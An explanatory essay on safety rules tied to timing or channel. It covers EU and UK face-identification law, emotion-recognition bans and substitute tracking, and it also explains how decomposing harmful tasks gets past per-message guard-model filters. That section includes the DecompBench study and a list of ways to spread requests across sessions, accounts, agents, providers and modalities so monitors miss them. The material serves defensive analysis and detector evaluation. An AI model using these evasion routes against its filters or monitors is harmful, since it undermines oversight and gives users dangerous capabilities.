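# Safety rules based on timing or modality, and how splitting a task into steps defeats them

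## What timing and modality rules restrict

Many AI safeguards restrict when or through which channel people may use a capability, but not what it lets them achieve. For example, the European Union's AI Act bans police from using live face identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. Police would break the ban if they installed face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to spot wanted people, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. They may still run the same search on recorded footage, subject to extra safeguards.

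The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* illustrate the difference with a concert. A system that screens all visitors as they walk in performs real-time identification, because it matches their biometric data (measurements of the face, voice, gait and so on) to a database as the cameras capture it, or without significant delay. If the venue only films the visitors, and someone runs identification software on the footage after an incident, that is retrospective identification, which EU law calls "post" identification.

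A filter on an AI system can work the same way. Companies often screen a language model's inputs and outputs with a guard model, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which introduces a test set called DecompBench, shows how little context such a filter may have. The researchers had a language model break 253 harmful tasks into steps, six on average. To check that the steps looked harmless, they gave each one to three guard models without the original task or the neighbouring steps. A deployed filter that works this way can refuse a dangerous request that arrives in one message, but it never receives the whole request when the steps are spread over six.

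In both cases a person can still get what the safeguard seemed to deny, whether that is the name of someone in a crowd or the complete answer. The gap in the EU ban is deliberate, since legislators wrote separate provisions for searching recordings. But a company that filters messages one at a time usually hasn't decided to allow a request split into six parts.

### Timing, modality and capability

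A timing rule applies or not depending on when data is processed or how steps are spaced. A modality rule depends on the kind of input or channel, such as face, voice, text or metadata (data about a message or call, such as its sender and time). A capability rule restricts what a person can achieve, whatever the timing or channel.

The EU's ban on inferring employees' emotions at work depends partly on modality. According to the European Commission, it covers a system that infers emotion from how an employee types, because typing rhythm is biometric data, but not one that infers emotion from the text the employee writes.

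Companies mix these types of rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, which is a timing rule, and weapons development, which is a capability rule. Other clauses, such as the one against profiling people without authorisation, may still cover a later search of recordings. The policies also forbid using OpenAI's models or their outputs to train substitutes for them, and the drafters anticipated several workarounds. The restriction still applies if someone trains on the outputs later, if the work is for another party, or if a third person does it on the user's behalf.

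In July 2025, Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* had two neighbouring clauses on police use of face recognition. One barred its use by or for state and local police in the United States, whether the footage was live or recorded. The other applied to police worldwide but covered only real-time face recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, so whether it applied depended on both the timing and the type of camera.

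Timing is often one condition among several. The EU ban applies only when a remote identification system is used in real time, in a publicly accessible space, and for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that all these criteria must be met, so an activity that fails any one of them falls outside the ban, though other rules may still govern it.

Each rule or filter also has a unit of judgement, the stretch of activity it examines at once, such as a message, session, account or day. A session is one conversation or one run of an AI agent (a language model that calls software tools and reads the results in a loop). Its context carries into the next session only if the system stores it. A stateless filter judges each unit without memory of earlier ones, as the guard models in the DecompBench check did. A stateful detector keeps and combines evidence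 from earlier units.

The live ban also has a unit of judgement, though lawyers would not call it that. The unit is one continuous process of capture, comparison and identification. If a significant delay follows the capture, filming and searching become two separate acts, and the ban covers neither.

### When a task counts as split

Decomposition means dividing a forbidden task into steps, none of which achieves it alone. A fragment is one such step as the AI system or filter sees it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the condition formally. Let $h$ be the forbidden goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests. The requests are a decomposition of $h$ when

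$$\bigcup_{i} q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i \in \{1, \dots, k\}.$$

The symbol $\models$ here means "suffices to accomplish". All the requests together accomplish $h$, and no single one does.

Suppose a treasure hunt has a prize in one of a hundred lockers, arranged in ten rows and ten columns, and the organisers have told the help-desk chatbot never to reveal which one. A visitor asks which row the prize is in, and later asks which column. Either answer alone narrows the search to ten lockers, but together they identify the right one. A filter that blocks any reply naming a locker would allow both replies.

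The formal condition is all-or-nothing, which seems a little artificial in the puzzle. Once the visitor knows the row, a blind guess succeeds one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred, yet under the definition the first question has accomplished nothing. The definition doesn't specify how much partial progress is too much, so filter designers have to decide that themselves.

The condition also does not guarantee that a split task escapes notice. For example, asking "Which row is the prize in?" would alert any attentive attendant. Pramod and colleagues treat evasion as a separate step, in which the adversary searches for fragments that the monitor does not flag. Whether a fragment passes therefore depends on the filter as well as the task. The DecompBench researchers aimed for a split in which no single step contains both the operation and the details that make it harmful. In the treasure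 hunt, that would mean asking how to open a locker and which locker to open in separate messages.

The visitor still has to put the answers together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes three stages: the user divides the task, gets an answer to each part from the target model, and works out the original task from the answers. The user can do the last stage on paper, where no filter operates. Each question is harmless on its own, so the user doesn't need a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. The description assumes that the user could not answer the questions without the stronger model, since a visitor who already knew the row and column would gain nothing by asking.

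The smallest gap the visitor can use is the one between two messages in a conversation. It defeats a filter that reads single messages, but a monitor that reads the whole conversation has both questions in front of it. Wider boundaries hide more:

- Time: the visitor asks about the row today and the column next month, which hides the first question from a detector that examines a day's activity at once. A delay can also take processing outside a rule that covers only live use.
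- Session: a fresh conversation hides the earlier answer from the model, and from any filter that starts each session with an empty memory.
- Account: a second account, or a friend's, hides the connection from a detector that keeps its history account by account.
- Agent: two AI agents take one question each, which hides the whole from both of them and from a monitor attached to only one.
- Provider: the visitor puts the questions to chatbots from two companies, and each company's logs hold half the story.
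- Modality: one question goes in as text and the other as a photograph of the locker wall, which hides the second from a filter that reads only text.

A person can combine these. A detector with a memory for each account joins up that account's sessions and still misses the friend.

### Why people write rules of this kind

There are several good reasons for rules based on timing or channel, even if such rules can look naive. In explaining why the EU singles out live identification, the European Commission follows the Act's preamble and points to the immediate impact of real-time systems and the limited opportunity to check or correct their results. An officer with a doubtful match on a recording can compare photographs the next morning, but an officer with a doubtful live match has only seconds to decide as the person walks past. The Commission generally counts a delay as significant at least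 once the person has probably left the place. This line follows a real difference in what police can do, since after that point they may still learn who was there but can no longer use the match to stop that person on the spot.

The Commission's other argument gives less support to a rule based on timing. It warns that live systems can create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling. But someone who avoids a demonstration for fear of being identified has nearly as much to fear from later being identified from a recording. While legislators were still negotiating the Act, CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, called the distinction between live and later use "arbitrary", as reported in Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. That criticism seems about right for the fear of surveillance, but too strong for the risk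 of a wrongful stop.

Filters that act on one message at a time are also useful because some harm is irreversible. Once an agent has sent confidential data to an outsider, nobody can take it back, and Pramod and colleagues give this as a reason why catching misuse afterwards may not be enough. A filter can block a reply before it is sent, which a later review cannot do even if it is better informed.

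Timing and channel are also comparatively easy to observe. A log can show when a camera captured a face, when the software compared it with the database, and whether an input was speech or text. The European Commission bases its distinction on timing partly because the same devices increasingly do both live and later identification, so an inspector could not tell a banned use from a permitted one by examining the hardware. However, the Act does not define a significant delay, and authorities will have to assess it case by case.

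Intent is much harder to see. The treasure-hunt visitor who asks about the row may want the prize, or may be a steward who needs to know which aisle to keep clear, and both may type the same words. A filter that refuses the question also blocks the steward. Narrow rules allow much ordinary activity of this sort. For example, they let an airport gate compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and they let a newspaper analyse the emotional tone of its own articles.

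A capability rule has to permit such uses separately. OpenAI, for example, supplements its rule on substitute models with a statement that customers may use its models for research, software development, evaluation and product development within the stated boundaries. The drafter of a capability rule must also list the outcomes to forbid, which a rule about live processing does not require. Pramod and colleagues regard the full set of harmful goals as unknowable in advance, so any such list would be incomplete.

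### How to score a detector

If a safeguard is to recognise misuse from evidence, people need a way to measure how well it does so. Suppose a company examines 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are misuse, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that it flags, here 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged activity that is real misuse, here 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%, so a reviewer would open about thirteen flagged sessions for each real case. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which here is about 0.14.

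If the same detector is given 5,000 sessions of misuse and 5,000 legitimate ones, with recall still at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, it flags 4,000 of the first and 500 of the second. Precision rises to 89% and F1 to 0.84, although the detector is no better than before. Test sets often have this even balance. For example, the main set of split tasks that Pramod and colleagues built contains 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones. Because misuse is rare in real traffic, they report recall at a false positive rate below 10% instead of F1. That limit is still high for a large service, where flagging a tenth of legitimate traffic could mean a million false alarms in ten million sessions.

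The figures also depend on whether errors are counted per message or per session, and the two rates are comparable only after conversion. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages sounds far stricter than the one in the table, but if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of ten legitimate messages is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%.

Ordinary recall is also the same whether a flag comes before or after the harm. Pramod and colleagues therefore divide recall into early, timed and late flags. They give credit only when the first flag comes between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the action that carries out the overall goal. A flag on the opening message gets no credit because the agent has not yet committed to any harm, and a flag after the final action gets none because the damage is complete. On a harmless run, a flag at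 any point is still a false positive.

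## Live and retrospective face identification in EU and UK law

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans live face identification, with three exceptions that each have strict conditions. Article 26(10) sets looser conditions for searching recordings. The United Kingdom has no comparable ban, and in November 2026 its government announced a statutory framework for police use of biometrics.

### What the ban covers

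The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list five conditions for the ban: a remote identification system, its actual use, real time, a publicly accessible space and a law-enforcement purpose.

A system is remote if it identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance. Surveillance cameras on the ceiling of a metro station are remote, but a ticket gate that recognises passengers who deliberately step up to it is not. The cameras are still remote if a notice tells passengers about them, because knowing about a camera is not active involvement.

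A publicly accessible space can be privately owned and can charge for entry, so concert halls, stadiums and shops all count. Prisons, border checkpoints, online spaces and workplaces with controlled entry do not. At an airport, the ban covers the common areas but not passport control. In one of the Commission's examples, a park in a gated estate is generally a publicly accessible space during its public opening hours but not outside them.

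The law-enforcement condition covers private companies only when they act on behalf of the police, who must instruct and supervise them. The ban therefore applies to a transport company that the police direct to watch for a suspect, but not to a bank that looks for fraudsters for its own purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that such an organisation would still have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A company acting for itself can presumably still tell the police when it recognises a suspect, so the difference may matter little to passers-by.

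*How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the digital-rights network EDRi, lists only "some uses" of live identification by police among the Act's bans. EDRi still values the bans as a precedent, because industry and conservative lawmakers had opposed banning any use of AI.

### The three exceptions

Even when all five conditions hold, police may use real-time identification if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

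- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence on a list in the Act's Annex II, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

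Annex II lists sixteen offences. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that none of them has a common European definition. For example, some countries define rape by the lack of consent, while others, such as France, did not at the time of the article. Police in two countries could therefore investigate the same conduct but have different powers to look for the suspect with live cameras.

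The exceptions give police no power by themselves. A member state must first pass a law that adopts one or more of them. Until it does, the Commission considers all live use that meets the five conditions unlawful, even in a kidnapping. This has been the position since 2 February 2025.

Once a national law exists, each use needs advance approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision binds the police. In a real emergency the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum describes further limits. Police must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it, must register it, and must notify two regulators of each use. They must limit the search in time and area and, except in some terrorism cases, may look only for a specifically targeted individual. Two trained people must separately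 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### Searching recordings

The Act classes retrospective identification as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), as Giannini and Tas describe it in Verfassungsblog, police may request authorisation before the search or, even without an emergency, up to 48 hours after it. They need no authorisation if they are using the system to identify a potential suspect for the first time.

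Suppose a man robs a shop and a camera films his face. Under Article 26(10), detectives do not need authorisation to compare a still image with a database of custody photographs to find out who he is. They do need authorisation if they then want to search a week of the city's footage to see where the man, now a named suspect, went after the robbery. The exemption is large, because identifying someone from an image of their face is probably the most common reason for police to search a recording.

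Giannini and Tas regard the two sets of safeguards as largely similar, and criticise the Act for giving people too little protection against a practice that legislators had meant to prohibit. The comparison is fair for a live search that falls under an exception. When no exception applies, the difference is much greater, because a judge can approve a search of a recording but not the equivalent live search.

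### When a delay becomes significant

Which rules apply then depends on when a live search becomes a retrospective one. Article 3(42) of the Act counts identification after a limited short delay as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly. *Recital 17* of the Act's preamble, as published by the European Commission, makes the same point about "minor delays". It associates real-time systems with live or near-live material, and retrospective ones with pictures or footage that existed before anyone used the system on the people shown.

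Neither provision gives a number of minutes, so the remaining guide is the Commission's test of whether the person has probably left the place. For example, suppose a camera films a woman entering a railway station. Police want to compare her face with a list of suspects, and none of the exceptions applies.

| Time until the match | Where she probably is | Likely status of the search |
|---|---|---|
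| Two seconds | At the entrance | Real-time, so the ban applies |
| Twenty minutes | On a train, or in the station café | Uncertain |
| One day | Elsewhere | Retrospective, so Article 26(10) is the relevant rule |

With a twenty-minute delay, whether the search counts as real-time or retrospective depends on how long people stay in the building. Most passengers have left a station by then, which suggests the search is retrospective. If the same camera stood at the door of a concert hall, the woman would still be in her seat and officers could go in and find her. The Commission describes real-time systems as tools for a quick reaction, and this search would serve that purpose. The same software with the same delay might therefore be lawful at the station and unlawful at the concert hall.

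The Commission calls a delay significant "at least" when the person has probably left, which leaves open whether a shorter delay could be enough. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation.

A network of cameras is a harder case. Suppose software analyses footage from every camera in a city centre twenty minutes after it is recorded. By the time the software matches a face, the person has usually left that camera's view, so on a literal reading each match is retrospective. Yet an operator could follow her across the city with a twenty-minute delay, and officers could catch up with her if she stopped for lunch. A court would have good reason to treat this as real-time identification, because the Act's drafters evidently meant to prevent built-in delays of this kind. The police would also have a respectable argument that it is retrospective,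 since twenty minutes is long for a "minor" delay.

Campaigners have proposed a minimum delay of 24 hours instead. An inspector could check compliance from timestamps, without guessing where anyone had gone, and the city-wide system would clearly break the ban. But police would lose some quick searches that few people would call mass surveillance. If a man attacked a passenger on a platform at noon, officers could not run the footage through a database until noon the next day unless an exception applied. A fixed period would also do little to ease the fear of later identification, since police could search the recordings a day later.

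### The ban came first and the other rules moved back

The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those for retrospective identification, were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, the main duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

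Remote identification systems are in the standalone group because Annex III of the Act lists them. Article 26 contains the duties of organisations that deploy high-risk systems, so the authorisation rule in Article 26(10) very probably moved to December 2027 with the rest. However, noze describes the postponement only in general terms and does not specifically mention Article 26(10).

If the paragraph was postponed, the distinction between live and retrospective identification temporarily matters more than legislators intended. For 34 months, from February 2025 to December 2027, the AI Act's ban applies to police who match a face within seconds, while police who wait a day do not yet need the authorisation the Act will require. The city-wide system with the twenty-minute delay would be especially attractive in this period, because neither provision would apply to it if its delay were accepted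 as making it retrospective.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, also applies. It allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and national law authorises it. Giannini and Tas reported in December 2024 that Italy and the Netherlands, among others, had merely copied the directive's wording into national law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers such copied wording too imprecise to serve as a legal basis. On that view, police in those countries needed a more specific national law before they could use face identification, whether live or on recordings.

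### Whether live identification is worse

The Commission's reasons for stricter rules on live identification include its immediate effect on people, the lack of time for checks, and the risk of bias. Inaccurate systems can produce results biased by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, and these do more damage when an officer has to act on them at once. Live systems also let police follow a person who is moving, for example to see which way a suspect is escaping. A search of recordings can reconstruct the route, but too late for police to intercept the suspect.

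Giannini and Tas argue in Verfassungsblog that retrospective identification could be even more intrusive than live identification, because police can search more material than a live camera supplies and have more time to process it. They too think that the prospect of later identification can keep people away from public events.

The point about larger datasets also weakens the argument about mistakes. Suppose a camera films 20,000 faces a day, and the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000 to a given person's photograph. A live search for that person would produce an average of 0.2 false matches a day. A search of thirty days of recordings would compare 600,000 faces and produce six. Investigators would have time to check all six, which an officer in the street would not, but they would have more innocent people to rule out. If the live system searched for a thousand people at once,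 it would produce about 200 false matches a day, so the size of the list matters as much as the timing.

Recordings also let police choose their target later. A live system can find only people who are already on the watchlist when they walk past, but police can search footage of a March rally for someone who first interested them in June. A rule meant to stop police from compiling records of where people go and whom they meet would therefore have to restrict searches of recordings about as tightly as live identification.

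### Italy

According to Padella's *AI Act all'italiana* (2026), Italy was the first European country to move to regulate police use of AI under the Act. Its Council of Ministers approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026, and much of the argument that followed was about the distinction between live and later identification.

In July, the Italian data protection authority objected to blanket biometric processing of people at public places and events. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Rights and Digital Technology* reports that the authority considered this inconsistent with the AI Act, which it reads as permitting only targeted searches after the event. Under this reading, police could not convert every face in a stadium into searchable data on arrival and merely postpone the search. Doing so would complete most of the processing needed for live identification before anyone committed an offence.

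Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson who called face recognition in publicly accessible spaces a prohibited practice under the Act. This overstates the ban, which does not cover recordings or the three excepted purposes. Eunews (2026) more precisely described the dispute as being about the boundary between the ban and its exceptions, and noted that Article 8 of the draft largely repeated the exceptions in the Act. Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office against what they called Italy's "Big Brother".

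The government approved a revised text on 4 August. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that police may store footage of squares, stadiums, marches and other events with particular public-order needs, but may not process it biometrically in advance. They may run face recognition on it only after an offence, and must delete the images after seven days. noze adds that they may keep images longer if an investigation is open, but may not add material collected later to an existing reference database.

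This puts the Commission's concert example into law almost exactly. The seven-day limit eventually takes the capability away, which a rule about delay cannot do. The Italian rules also appear stricter than Article 26(10) in one respect. According to il Giornale, police may use later recognition only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, not to search for a suspect in huge archives of images. The EU provision, by contrast, exempts the first identification of a suspect from authorisation.

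The decree has separate routes for authorising live identification for prevention and for criminal investigation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* describes the preventive route in the August text. Senior police commanders may ask to use live recognition to prevent specific threats, or to find missing persons and victims of certain crimes. A public prosecutor decides, and must define the area and specify the people sought. The authorisation lasts at most fifteen days and can be extended once by up to fifteen more. Police may compare faces only with a database created for that purpose. In a criminal investigation, a judge decides instead.

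Italian newspapers called this a double check by prosecutor and judge, but accounts of the text indicate that each search needs approval from only one of them, depending on the route. Some members of the governing majority had wanted a judge for preventive use as well. The government's position is defensible under the AI Act, which requires a judicial or independent administrative authority, because Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary. However, a prosecutor may be less detached from the police than a judge would be.

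A clause on deletion is more troubling. If police run a live system without authorisation, they must stop at once, delete the data and disregard the results. But the August text exempts data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis" without listing the cases this covers, which the data protection authority had asked the government to define in law. A police force might argue that its cameras had recorded the crowd lawfully and that only the live matching was illegal. It could then keep the footage and search it the next day under the retrospective rules, which would undo much of the penalty for breaking the live rules.

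The final version, Legislative Decree 160/2026, took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The decree made live operations legally possible, although *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described this a day later as a deployment. Police still need a separate authorisation for each operation.

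### The United Kingdom

British police use both live face recognition, from vans or fixed cameras, and retrospective searches. In operator-initiated recognition, which falls between the two, an officer photographs a particular person, usually with a phone, and searches a database on the spot.

Operator-initiated use is hard to classify under EU rules. The European Commission considers that the live ban may apply, depending on the circumstances, when an officer covertly photographs someone with a mobile device and immediately searches a database. If the officer instead stops the person and asks her to face the camera, her part in the procedure might count as active involvement. The search might then not be remote, even though the match would be just as fast and the database just as large.

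The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that a police pilot of fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one a day. The suspects included people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. The Metropolitan Police said crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year.

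The arrests are good evidence that live cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they deter offences, because the announcement compares Croydon only with its own past and not with similar areas that had no cameras. It also omits the number of people scanned or wrongly flagged, so readers cannot calculate the system's precision or false positive rate.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven whom they found in breach of court orders or notification requirements. Police also stopped the other 79, and this kind of immediate effect on a person worries the European Commission. Police in an EU country would struggle to justify the operation under any of the three exceptions, because checking whether registered offenders are obeying their conditions is different from pursuing a suspect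 in a listed crime or preventing a specific, imminent threat. Supporters of the operation see the seven arrests as a reason not to adopt such narrow exceptions.

The British government describes the current legal requirements as a patchwork. It consulted on a replacement between December 2025 and February 2026, and drew on research with 3,920 adults in England and Wales. In its response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (4 November 2026), the Home Office promises a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies. The framework would also cover other biometrics and similar technologies, so police could not avoid it by identifying people by voice instead of face.

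A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. The Home Office says the body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government also plans a code of practice for police, a separate code for businesses such as shops, and a requirement for independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. It is spending £11 million to triple the number of live face-recognition vans, and police forces will be able to adopt a new algorithm for retrospective searches from 2027.

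Unlike the EU, the plan does not ban live use and list exceptions. Its most concrete limit is that use must be proportionate and based on intelligence, so police may use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. That makes sense for a van parked on a high street. It is harder to apply to a recording, because the people shown have usually left by the time officers search it, and the question is whether the police have a good enough reason to identify them. Parliament or the drafters of the code will need a separate test for those searches, such as a link to a particular offence.

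## Rules that cover one kind of data and miss another

People can get around a ban on live face identification by delaying the identification, or by reaching the same conclusion from a kind of data the rule does not cover. An employer who may not judge employees' moods from their voices can analyse their emails instead, and police who may not search for a person's face can search for their coat. The rule achieves less when the substitute data works well.

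### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads the ban as limited to systems that use it. The Act defines emotion recognition systems elsewhere by their use of biometric data, and the Commission wants the ban to have a similar scope. This reading is plausible, but the Court of Justice could decide that the ban also covers systems that infer emotions from written text.

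The Commission's examples lead to these results:

| What the system analyses | What it infers or records | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A call-centre worker's voice | Anger | Yes |
| The rhythm of an employee's typing | Emotion | Yes |
| The wording of a text | Emotion | No |
| A customer's voice | Anger | No |
| A news presenter's face | Number of smiles | No |
| A professional driver's condition | Fatigue | No |

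Suppose a call centre converts its recorded calls to text, and a language model rates each worker's irritation from the words alone. The Commission does not discuss this case, but the ban probably does not apply, because the words in a transcript are not obviously biometric data. The manager still gets the same kind of report about the same call. If the transcript also marks where the worker raised her voice, and the model relies on those marks, the ban probably applies. The Commission counts detecting a raised voice as emotion recognition only if someone uses it to infer an emotion.

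An employer can also use a system that doesn't identify emotions itself. For example, a supermarket could count its cashiers' smiles and leave the manager to conclude who is unhappy. The Commission considers that the ban still applies if a company tries the cruder trick of relabelling emotions as "attitudes".

The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on the grounds that the science is doubtful, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students. That imbalance is just as great when an employer analyses emails, so limiting the ban to biometric data leaves much of the problem unaddressed. However, extending the ban to text would also affect ordinary software, such as a writing assistant that warns an employee that her draft sounds curt.

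Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, takes the broader approach. It forbids delivery apps and similar companies from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. This is close to a capability rule, because a delivery company can't avoid it by analysing a transcript instead of a courier's voice.

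Two other bans in the AI Act have similar gaps. The ban on untargeted scraping to build recognition databases covers faces but not voice samples. The ban on inferring sensitive traits such as religion from biometric data does not, in the Commission's view, cover sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses. Yet a cross on a necklace is much better evidence of someone's religion than the shape of their face.

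### Following people by their clothes and build

At least a dozen US states limit the use of face recognition, according to Marketplace (2025). Maine and Montana bar police from using it on live video, and San Francisco and Oakland ban it almost completely. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) describes Track, a tool from the video analytics company Veritone that works without using people's faces. Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities.

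A Track user picks attributes such as body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and the software finds people who match. It can also assemble a timeline of one person's movements across cameras. It can process footage in which no face is visible, so police can search recordings that face recognition could not use. At the time of the article it worked only on recordings, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the company was less than a year from running it on live video.

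Steelberg said the idea behind Track was to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Another Veritone manager called it a "culling tool" that finds the important parts of videos, and denied that it was a general surveillance tool. The company maintains that Track uses no biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. That claim is harder to accept for body size than for a rucksack. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told MIT Technology Review that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day, and that following them across many recordings is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

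Some arithmetic suggests when he is right. Suppose one passenger in twenty wears a red coat, one in ten carries a grey rucksack, one in ten wears white trainers, and these choices are independent. One passenger in 2,000 then has all three. Among 20,000 people in a station, about ten will fit the description, which is too many to single anyone out. But if the software has just tracked the person out of one camera's view, and only 100 other people reach the next camera within a minute, the expected number of chance matches is 0.05. Clothing is therefore useful for following someone from camera to camera, but it doesn't supply her name and is a poor way to find her next week if she is wearing a different coat.

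The article also does not establish whether any police force used Track in a place that bans face recognition, so it is good evidence that a substitute was on sale, but not that police used it to evade a ban.

EU law would cover more of what Track does. The AI Act's preamble lists body shape, gait and posture among the features that biometric systems recognise, and the Commission accepts that following a person can count as biometric identification. A live search by a person's build might therefore fall under the real-time ban, but a search by coat alone probably would not.

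By 2026 police could run similar searches on cameras that most Americans associate with number plates. Chemello (2026) reported in *Surprise, Surprise* that Flock, which runs a nationwide camera network, has a search tool called FreeForm that finds vehicles and people by visual characteristics. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used it at least hundreds of times to look for people by build, hat or work clothes, and sometimes by race or signs of political affiliation. Constantin (2026), in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, describes another Flock tool that lets police search for people by how they drive, without a plate or a name.

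Flock says it will not add face recognition to its devices, but that promise does not bind other companies that handle its footage. Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition*, reported that a firm called VIDIZMO was offering to add it, telling a Tennessee police official that investigators could search Flock data by face on VIDIZMO's platform. VIDIZMO's chief executive said the firm had not yet run face recognition on Flock footage or built the export tool, according to Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026).

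State bills from 2026 vary in how well they would deal with substitution:

- Minnesota: the bill would bar state and local agencies from using a "face surveillance system" or information from one, as described in Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition* (2026). That is strict, but a tool that ignores faces would probably escape it.
- Hawaii: the Hawaii Legislature's *SB 2049* (2026) would restrict "biometric surveillance technology", with exceptions such as reasonable suspicion of a crime. Veritone would presumably reply that Track is not biometric.
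- Colorado: the bill summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Surveillance Technology by Law Enforcement* would set general duties for all surveillance technology, and require a warrant for face recognition except in emergencies. Police searching by clothing would have to follow the general duties but probably would not need the warrant.

A state can also restrict the cameras themselves, which leaves police with less footage to search. Florida and Texas moved to curb plate-reading cameras in September 2026. But EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) points out that Florida's order does not affect cameras on city streets or county roads, and that local agencies in Texas may still buy cameras with other money.

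### Telephone records

Lawyers and computer scientists had a similar argument about telephones long before AI video search. US law protects the content of a call more strongly than its metadata. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a suspect dialled. The distinction became controversial in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' call records in bulk.

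In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested how much such records reveal. Their 823 volunteers installed an Android app that gave the researchers their call and text logs and information from their Facebook profiles. The logs covered about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages but did not include what anyone said or wrote.

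The researchers first tried to match the phone numbers to names. Automated searches of Facebook, Yelp and Google's business listings identified 32% of 30,000 randomly chosen numbers. When the researchers added manual searches and a cheap commercial database, they identified 82% of a sample of 250. They also used the locations of the businesses that participants called to infer their home cities, and were right for 57% of the participants they tested.

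The researchers learned much more from some logs. One volunteer had calls with a cardiology practice, a medical laboratory, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this person had an irregular heartbeat and confirmed it using public sources.

The naming results are strong evidence that a phone number gives little anonymity. The heart case shows that a sensitive inference is possible, but not how often one would be correct, because the researchers chose striking examples. Someone who calls a cardiologist may be making an appointment for her father, which would be clear from the content of the call but not from the metadata.

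### Images and text in AI models

In the telephone study, one kind of data revealed what the law protected in another. With AI models, the harm may appear only when two kinds of data are combined. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can leave her dog "here" for an hour and attaches a photograph of a car parked in full sun. Neither the question nor the photograph is dangerous by itself, but if the chatbot says yes, the dog could die from the heat.

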